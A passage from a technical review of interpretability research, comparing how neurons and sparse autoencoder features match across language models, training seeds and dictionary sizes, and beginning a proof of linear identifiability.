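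Two later studies, one of them co-written by Cammarata, tested parts of this in more detail. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, studies what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a fairly direct test of mixing, because a neuron whose fixed vector combined "cat" and "car" would add both whenever it fired.

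In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage on which the neuron fires from random text 95 per cent of the time. They still found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

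The reception has been divided. According to the *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), makes a more specific objection. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens had been sorted before reaching them. So even if every neuron is easy to describe, a full explanation of one token may still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

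These results count against superposition among a layer's neurons, but not necessarily elsewhere. A Transformer also has a residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, and that having it among the neurons as well would cause too much interference. Counting neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes the first claim plausible. Its 32 layers have 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If those neurons represent more than 4,096 different things, their directions in the stream have to overlap, even if each neuron represents only one thing.

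A clean neuron also may not have a counterpart in another model. According to Cammarata, a small network has one car neuron where a large one has many, so their car neurons would not match one-to-one. The GPT-2 models were all the same size, so size can't explain why so few of their neurons matched, although neurons that started out alike might have come to respond to different additional inputs. Repeating the count of matching neurons on versions of a modern model trained from different seeds would be a good test of whether easily described neurons are also universal.

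### When mixing hides a match

The other explanation for the low share is that the features match and the neurons mix them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much this lowers a score. Suppose that one model has a neuron for tennis alone, while the nearest neuron in the other mixes tennis, cats and algebra equally. If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With *n* features in the mixture it is

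$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Neurons can also fail to match when two models mix features to the same degree. If neurons in the first model combine features (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and those in the second combine (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, each neuron shares one of its two features with its closest counterpart, and their correlation is 0.5. No neuron in either model has a good match, even though both models contain every feature.

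Longon and colleagues then trained small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, training each size from two random seeds. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5, even when they counted only the features both networks had learned. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the latents instead, using Khosla and Williams's soft matching. The matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to 1 for those with 32, where both networks had learned nearly all the features. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons, probably because the two had few features in common.

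A longer list of mostly zeros might match better for reasons unrelated to features. To control for this, Longon and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders with random weights. They found similar increases in the deep layers of image classifiers that differed only in their seed. In a looser test, they fitted a linear map from one network to the neurons of another, and the fit improved when they used the first network's latents as input. Using latents also improved predictions of human brain scans.

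Before improving the architecture, Cammarata also found neurons in the deep layers of image classifiers hard to interpret. The two results may therefore be compatible, if some networks mix features in their later layers and better-designed ones mostly don't. However, Longon and colleagues can guarantee a perfect match between latents only by assuming that both models contain the same features. In real networks, whose features are unknown, a higher score shows that the latents match better than the neurons, not that the models share all their features.

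### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from different language models in two steps. The first is to find a partner for each latent. They ran the same text through both models and paired latent $i$ of the first dictionary with the latent of the second whose activations correlated with it most:

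$$\text{partner}(i) = \arg\max_j\ \text{corr}(f^A_i,\, f^B_j).$$

The correlation is computed over tokens, so both models must split text into the same tokens. The matching rule gives a partner even to latents with no real counterpart, so Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose latents had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens. They also removed cases where several latents had the same partner.

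The second step is to check whether the paired latents have the same arrangement in both models. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and Lan and colleagues compared these directions with representational similarity analysis (RSA) and SVCCA, treating latents the way other researchers treat inputs. In the Wimbledon example, the direction for "a final" was closer to "tennis" than to "England". The RSA score would be high if the second model's "final" latent were also closer to "tennis", and if similar relationships matched across thousands of latents.

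They did this for eight pairs of models, including Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was the average score for random pairings of the latents. In the middle layers, the properly paired latents had high similarity. Groups of latents about one subject, such as emotions, also had notable similarity compared with random pairings within the group and with random groups of the same size.

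The filters weaken this evidence. Lan and colleagues report that scores were much lower when they kept the "non-concept" pairs. They may be right that those pairs were bad matches, but then the result describes only the latents that have a good match and doesn't show how many do. The evidence is also weaker because many of the models were closely related.

The second step also adds less than one might expect. If a rotation $R$ maps one model's activations onto the other's, and a latent in each model represents the same thing, then the second latent's direction should be close to $R$ times the first's. Rotations preserve angles, so the two sets of directions would automatically have the same arrangement. This would also be true of latents for compounds such as "tennis final".

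Lan and colleagues hypothesize that the spaces of latents are similar up to a rotation, even if the individual latents differ. They do not claim that the dictionaries contain the models' true, atomic features. They had reason to be cautious, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the *same* model from different seeds disagree on many latents.

### One dictionary for several models

That disagreement is a problem for methods that train dictionaries separately and match them afterwards. The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models at once. Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, encode one randomly chosen model's activations for each batch of inputs and learn to reconstruct every model's activations from that code.

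*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a version for language models on four models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models split text differently, so *SharedSAE* first cuts it into stretches that end at the same place for all four. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a code $\mathbf{a}_m$ over the shared list of latents, and its own decoder. Latent 17, for example, has the same position in the list for every model, but each decoder has its own direction for it.

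In half of the training steps, the models vote on which latents may fire:

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\|\mathbf{a}_m\|}\right).$$

Dividing by the length keeps a model with large activations from outweighing the others. In the other half, the selection is based on one random model alone, so that the dictionary will later work with a single model. The decoders have to rebuild each model's activations from its own code and from every other model's code.

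The baselines were a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and three earlier kinds of shared dictionary, all trained on the same language models. The middle column gives the average share of variance each method explains when a model selects its own latents, and the last column gives the share when one model's code is used to reconstruct another's activations.

| Dictionary | Own activations | Another model's activations |
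|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, one per model | 0.831 | |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | |

(For SharedSAE and SPARC, all four models voted on the latents in the last column. The crosscoder doesn't choose latents separately for each model.)

SharedSAE explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as the dedicated dictionaries. Its latents also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of the dedicated dictionaries, which Ognev and colleagues matched afterwards. They paired each dedicated latent with its best match, which favours the dedicated dictionaries in this comparison.

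Joint training pushes a dictionary toward this agreement. If latent 17 stood for tennis in one model and cats in another, reconstructing the second model's activations from the first model's code would fail, which would raise the training loss. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may directly reflect the training objective. For example, SPARC's latents had the highest correlations of all when the active latents were selected jointly across models, but not when they were selected separately for each model. Separate selection makes the comparison fairer, but SharedSAE's encoders had still been trained throughout to make similar selections.

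The small increase in reconstruction error is more informative than the correlations, since models with very different contents should not fit into one dictionary so easily. But a shared dictionary need not consist of the models' own features. If a rotation maps model A's activations onto model B's, it also turns any dictionary for A, however arbitrary, into one for B that fits equally well and has the same latents firing on the same inputs. Given the transfer experiments with rotations, SharedSAE should therefore succeed about as well as it does, whether or not there is one correct dictionary.

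For auditors, that may not matter much. Among the latents with clear descriptions, one set of labels described the shared latents about as well as separate labels described the dedicated ones. Researchers can add a new model later by training only an encoder and decoder for it, while keeping the dictionary and its labels fixed. Reconstruction for the new model was then nearly as good as with its own dictionary. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these models can share a dictionary, and treat the Platonic and linear representation hypotheses as possible explanations.

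### Attributes, strengths and noise

Bangachev and colleagues are more ambitious. They argue that sparse linear features are the reason why representations agree at all. On their account, a model $f$ represents an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X)) + \eta(X).$$

The signal $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the input has. It is the same for every model, but the other terms can differ. $M(X)$ is how strongly the model represents each attribute ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry), and the columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions. Bangachev and colleagues count both as bias, meaning tendencies particular to each model. The last term, $\eta(X)$, is noise from limited training.

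The inner product of two inputs then splits into three parts, which come from the attributes they share, overlaps between the directions of different attributes, and noise. Suppose every headline has four attributes with a strength of 0.5 each. Two headlines that share three attributes get 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from the first part, and two that share only one get 0.25. If no two directions have an inner product above 0.02, the overlaps can add or subtract at most 16 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08. If the noise vectors have a length of at most 0.05, noise can add or subtract at most about 0.15. The first pair therefore has an inner product of at least 0.52 and the second at most 0.48, so any model that meets these conditions places the first pair closer together.

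The account thus explains how models can share neighbourhoods without sharing distances. The first pair could have an inner product of 0.55 in one model and 0.95 in another. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that inputs that share enough attributes must be close, and that close inputs must share some attributes.

The guarantee weakens when the strengths vary. A model that represents one attribute very strongly could put two headlines that share it closer together than two that share three weaker ones. Among inputs with similar numbers of shared attributes, strengths and noise determine the order of similarity. The account should therefore predict worse agreement on close neighbours in a large pool of pictures, as Koepke and colleagues found between image and language models.

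To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations from text, image, image-text and language models. They dropped latents that fired on more than 10 per cent of inputs or on almost none. On captioned COCO photographs, neighbour overlap (*k* = 10) between most pairs of models was higher for the sparse codes than for the original dense activations, especially across modalities. The clearest case was the masked autoencoder, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden patches. It had matched other models unusually poorly in the 2024 experiments, and most of that gap disappeared with the sparse codes.

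The exceptions were mostly pairs of models of the same modality, whose agreement sometimes fell. Bangachev and colleagues explain that similar models have similar biases, which make their dense activations agree for reasons unrelated to the signal. This is plausible, but their account then fits both a rise and a fall within a modality, so the rise across modalities is a better test of it.

The rise may also have a simpler cause. Subtracting a model's average vector from its activations and rescaling them improved agreement for every pair of models, even without sparse features. A sparse autoencoder usually handles the average separately, and dropping the latents that fire on many inputs removes more of what the model's activations share across inputs. Some of the gain from sparse codes could come from removing these shared components rather than from finding the right attributes.

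They also matched latents one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall correlation, and repeated this after shuffling the inputs. The correlation without shuffling was thousands of standard deviations higher than with it. This rules out the possibility that the latents are unrelated, but with so many inputs, even a modest relation would produce a gap that large.

The account also gives another reason why wide models score higher on measures such as CKA. Gröger and colleagues attribute the higher scores to chance similarity between long vectors. Bangachev and colleagues point out that a wider layer has more room to keep its attributes' directions apart, which reduces the overlap term. The directions in their learned dictionaries overlapped less in wider models, but the raw activation vectors did not. Both effects could be real, and null calibration would subtract only the chance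 similarity.

The noise term led to the most specific prediction. If a model learns a word from *f* examples, the error in the word's representation should shrink in proportion to 1/√*f*, as the error of an average does. A word four times as common would have half the error. Bangachev and colleagues grouped the most common English words by frequency into overlapping sets of 500 and measured how well language models agreed with text embedding models on each set. Agreement fell as the words got rarer, and the decline was nearly linear in 1/√*f*. The trend persisted when they used only words that form a single token, or only words of one part of speech.

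Agreement between models could rise with word frequency even if their features weren't sparse, since noise would blur any kind of representation in the same way. None of the models studied had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may have learned rare words well enough to represent them similarly. But if the pattern holds, labels will transfer between models best for common concepts and worst for rare ones, which matters for auditing because the behaviour an auditor is looking for may well be rare.

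## Whether retraining a sparse autoencoder gives the same features

Comparisons of latents across models usually use a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, so the result depends on two autoencoder training runs as well as on the two models. A simple control is to train two autoencoders on the activations of a single model, with the same data and settings but different seeds. Any disagreement between their latents then comes from the autoencoders.

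Suppose 20 per cent of the latents in one model's dictionary have a match in another model's. If two dictionaries trained on the first model share 90 per cent of their latents, the two models look quite different. If those dictionaries share only 42 per cent, then 20 per cent is almost half the overlap one could expect even from identical models.

Starting two autoencoders from the same seed can also inflate the match between their latents. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that DeepMind told them every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed. Some of the matches may therefore come from the shared starting weights.

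### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the latents as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every encoder direction in one dictionary and every encoder direction in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average.
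2. Do the same for the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. The threshold for counting a latent as shared was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is fairly lenient because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but is still far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

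For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of the latents were shared across training runs. On Pythia, the shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those that used more latents per input. Longer training raised the fraction. TopK autoencoders, which keep the *k* largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, shared a smaller fraction across runs than ReLU autoencoders, which use a sparsity penalty instead.

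Among nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another dictionary fired on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. So a single training run probably misses some interpretable features.

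Other studies report higher figures. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. They used ReLU autoencoders, compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match, all of which make matches more likely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK autoencoders on a language model, rather than the fraction above a threshold. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also recommends reporting consistency alongside the reconstruction error.

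### Moving latents between dictionaries

Retraining a sparse autoencoder tests whether its dictionary is unique. Canonical features would also have to be complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues tested for both properties by comparing eight dictionaries they trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

An autoencoder's output is a sum with one term per latent, plus a constant, so researchers can move individual latents from one dictionary to another. Leask and colleagues call this stitching, and used it to test completeness:

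1. Take a latent from the larger dictionary and find its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, add the latent to the smaller dictionary. The reconstruction error usually falls, which means that the smaller dictionary lacked this information.
3. If the similarity is above 0.7, adding the latent usually raises the error, because the dictionary now represents the same thing twice. Swap it in instead, together with any related latents, and remove their counterparts from the smaller dictionary.

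For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was incomplete, because 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in it.

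The swaps also showed that larger dictionaries do more than add missing features. Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A latent for base64 text, for instance, had split into three, one of which fired on digits. If splitting were the only other change, each latent in the larger dictionary would resemble at most one in the smaller. But some resembled several, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble the latents for both "blue" and "square".

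### An autoencoder trained on a dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions, and the meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each one from about four of its own 2,304 directions.

The latent for rugby, for example, decomposed into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. With made-up weights, that could look like this:

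$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{rugby}} \approx 0.6\,\mathbf{m}_{\text{sports}} + 0.3\,\mathbf{m}_{\text{Ireland}} + 0.3\,\mathbf{m}_{\text{R}} + 0.1\,\mathbf{m}_{\text{leagues}}.$$

If the four parts are perpendicular and every direction has length 1, the parts account for 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.55 of the rugby direction's squared length. I chose the weights to match the real meta-SAE, which explained 55 per cent of the variance in the dictionary's directions. The other 45 per cent of the rugby direction's squared length could be noise or something specific to rugby that none of the parts contains.

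The parts carry a good deal of meaning. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that latents have components in common, but it doesn't show that the "rugby" latent is nothing more than its four components.

The components may not be atomic either. They closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a meta-SAE of another size might well find different components. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits their task.

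### Whether split features come back

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that if atomic features exist, a small dictionary should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They prove a version of this, assuming that no two features always occur together and that the dictionary uses a suitable number of latents per input. A second version covers cases where one feature implies another, as "jazz" implies "music".

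The test used two embedding models and nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Some of the other latents in the small dictionaries mixed several concepts. One fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary.

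Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. The figure for principal components was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent, so similar data alone probably don't explain the overlap.

The theory also predicts, more surprisingly, that broad features lost through splitting will return in even larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues saw this with latents that detect first letters. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for "a" fired on 96 per cent of the test cases starting with "ab" and 99 per cent of those starting with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, it fired on only 24 and 39 per cent of them, because new latents for "ab" and "as" fired instead. In much larger dictionaries, a general latent for "a" returned.

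When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest ones, this dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mostly from allowing too few active latents. This could also explain some of the compound latents that Leask and colleagues found, since their GPT-2 dictionaries used only 35 to 44 latents per token at every size. Peng and colleagues mostly increased the number with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. However, they studied embeddings of whole texts, not the inner layers of a language model, so it is unclear whether allowing more active latents would change the GPT-2 result.

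### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues looked more closely at the latents that fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

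The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the runs, but the rate varied widely between latents. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5 per cent.

Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed more of the unstable latents because those fire less than half as often. According to their descriptions, unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones.

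### One plane, two sets of axes

The individual unstable latents were different in every run, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents explained a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

For example, a clock face can stand for a plane inside a much larger space. One autoencoder has three latents in this plane, pointing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Every point on the face lies along one of these directions or between two of them, so the autoencoder can represent it by adding positive amounts of at most two latents. Another autoencoder, trained with a different seed, has latents pointing at 2, 6 and 10 o'clock and can also represent every point.

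Both autoencoders can exactly rebuild a point at 1 o'clock, at a distance of 1 from the centre, using two latents. The first uses 1.15 of its 12 o'clock latent and 0.58 of its 4 o'clock latent. The second uses 1.15 of its 2 o'clock latent and 0.58 of its 10 o'clock latent, so the sparsity penalty is the same. The two sets of latents span the same plane, but each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

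Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that this can produce unstable latents. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in many different directions and 20 confined to one plane. When they trained autoencoders with different random seeds, latents for the 80 almost always recurred, but those for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders still found a similar plane in each run.

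The 20 features in the plane were real, because the researchers had put them there. A model may therefore have definite features even where its autoencoders learn different ones. The autoencoders would naturally also differ if the plane held a single two-dimensional feature, such as the circle of weekdays, which has no correct axes. The seed test can't be used to distinguish a plane with many definite features from a plane with one two-dimensional feature.

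The real subspace also has far more dimensions than a clock face. In GPT-2, the effective dimension of the unstable latents was 59 to 65 per cent of the full 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. Two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

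### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A match between models could also come from the text they both process rather than from what they learned. One way to check is to train autoencoders on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe what makes each latent fire, then tested whether it could use the description to recognise the tokens on which the latent fires.

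In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores were near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The gap between random and trained networks was larger for small models, which fits an earlier study where the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

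However, the latents in random networks were simpler. They tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, because most words and concepts are rare, and that even a random network preserves this sparsity.

This matters for comparisons across models because latents for single tokens could easily match in two networks that have learned nothing. Such pairs would pass the keyword filter that Lan and colleagues used.

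Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at least for GPT-2, the stability of latents across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised version, the fraction of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. Autoencoders therefore do not produce reproducible latents from just any activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed an autoencoder's encoder or decoder directions at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited way from its random start. On trained language models, these restricted autoencoders explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for ordinary ones. Their latents were almost as easy to describe (0.87 against 0.90), and single latents identified known concepts almost as well (0.69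 against 0.72).

This helps explain why the features depend on the random seed. If an autoencoder can do almost as well while staying near its random starting directions, training only weakly pushes different runs toward the same dictionary.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The four kinds of autoencoder they tested all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features, which may be why frequent latents are more likely to recur.

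### More training data

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more, but it doesn't seem to eliminate the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the fraction of unstable latents fell quickly, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how fast a dictionary becomes useful with how fast its latents settle. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full autoencoder at 5 million tokens. Other scores, such as how well one can describe the latents, showed no consistent improvement with more data. The share of latents that matched the full dictionary, by the same criterion that Paulo and Belrose used, rose much more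 slowly. These are the figures for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that chooses the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs:

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well while having mostly different latents. Training on more data makes the latents more reproducible, but reproducible latents require far more data than good reconstruction does.

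Looser matching would have hidden differences between the features. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings for BatchTopK gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the latents. But for ReLU, one such pair with moderate similarity matched a latent for cancer and other medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

These figures may also be too high for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one case). With tens of thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights.

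### Ways to make dictionaries more reproducible

Researchers have tried several ways to make autoencoders' features more consistent across seeds, and most have drawbacks. The first four rows of the table come from Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared the alternatives with a standard TopK autoencoder on GPT-2. The standard autoencoder's latents were 52 per cent stable, and it explained 89.2 per cent of the variance. The last row comes from *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

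| Method | Effect on reproducibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 81% of latents stable | Explained variance falls to 83.3% |
| Training one dictionary for several sparsity levels | 72% of latents stable | Explained variance falls to 87.6% |
| Giving low-variance directions more weight in the error | Fewer unstable latents | Explained variance falls substantially |
| Pooling latents from several runs | Far fewer unstable latents | Several training runs |
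| Optimising the latents separately for each input | Average similarity of 0.84 across seeds | More computation per run |

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from dictionaries trained with several seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The pooled dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and its latents were slightly easier to describe. But it was slightly worse at targeted interventions, such as removing one concept without affecting others. Some latents became less reproducible during that last round of training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

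An ordinary encoder estimates all the latents in a single step, and its estimates are not the best for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these imperfect values. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that finds good values for each input before every update. They also added a penalty on latents that fire together and point in similar directions. Without this penalty, the method produced thousands of near-duplicates.

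Across four small vision and language models, matched decoder directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six existing kinds of autoencoder, but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. The latents also fired 13.3 per cent more consistently than those of the best alternative. Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters, where the extra computation would matter more.

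They also found some evidence that reproducibility is a sign of correctness. On artificial data with known features, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. But these data were constructed as sparse sums of features, so the result can't show that real activations have this structure.

Even when a dictionary's features are reproducible across seeds, they can change with the dictionary's size. Choi and colleagues found one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary for the image model CLIP. In a dictionary four times as large, they found six similar latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. If both the single latent and the six recur across seeds, retraining with different seeds gives no reason to prefer either dictionary.

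### What is left of a canonical list

No method so far recovers the same complete dictionary every time, but three weaker ideas survive.

The most promising finding is a stable core of features. In GPT-2, about half the latents recurred in nearly every run, and they carried most of the information that the autoencoder captured. These latents are the best candidates for features of the model rather than the autoencoder. They are also the ones to compare between models, since a latent that doesn't recur within one model is unlikely to recur in another. But the core depends on the size and type of the dictionary, and Llama's much larger dictionaries agreed less than Pythia's. A stable latent also isn't necessarily atomic, since a compound such as "tennis final" could be stable too.

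Stable subspaces are a weaker alternative to stable features. If autoencoders agree on a plane but not on its axes, researchers could compare whole planes across models without choosing axes. That would avoid false mismatches, but an auditor would have to interpret a region of activation space instead of a list of labelled features.

The third idea is to give up on finding a correct list of features and judge a dictionary only by whether it is useful. Paulo and Belrose take this view, as do Leask and colleagues. A finding can be more robust than the latents behind it. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations, where matched latents from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Its result about how localised the physics is in these networks still held when the networks themselves were retrained from different seeds. Repeating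 the whole analysis with several autoencoders on the same network would be a stricter test.

Auditors could still lose something by keeping only the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents had little effect, but they measured this on ordinary text, where a latent for a rarely pursued hidden goal would also have little effect.

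## When shared representations would imply canonical linear features

Two dictionaries can differ because the model has no definite list of features or because sparse autoencoders fail to find it, and retraining alone can't show which. Mathematicians and machine-learning theorists have studied when two models must have the same representation, and when a representation has only one correct division into sparse features. A representation is identifiable up to a class of changes, such as rotations, if the training objective determines it apart from changes in that class.

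### Equal outputs force a linear relation

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two models give the same probabilities, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map. This holds for a large family of models, including GPT-style language models and many image classifiers.

A model of this kind turns a text $x$ into a vector $\mathbf{h}(x)$ at its last hidden layer and has an output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$. Its probability for the next token is

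$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{h}(x))}{\sum_s \exp(\mathbf{u}_s\cdot\mathbf{h}(x))}.$$

Suppose that models A and B give every token the same probability after every text. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Pick two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Berlin". The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves
$$(\mathbf{u}^A_{\text{Paris}}-\mathbf{u}^A_{\text{Berlin}})\cdot\mathbf{h}_A(x) = (\mathbf{u}^B_{\text{Paris}}-\mathbf{u}^B_{\text{Berlin}})\cdot\mathbf{h}_B(x).$$
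2. Do this for as many pairs of tokens as the layer has neurons. With the differences between output vectors as the rows of two matrices, $D_A\mathbf{h}_A(x) = D_B\mathbf{h}_B(x)$.
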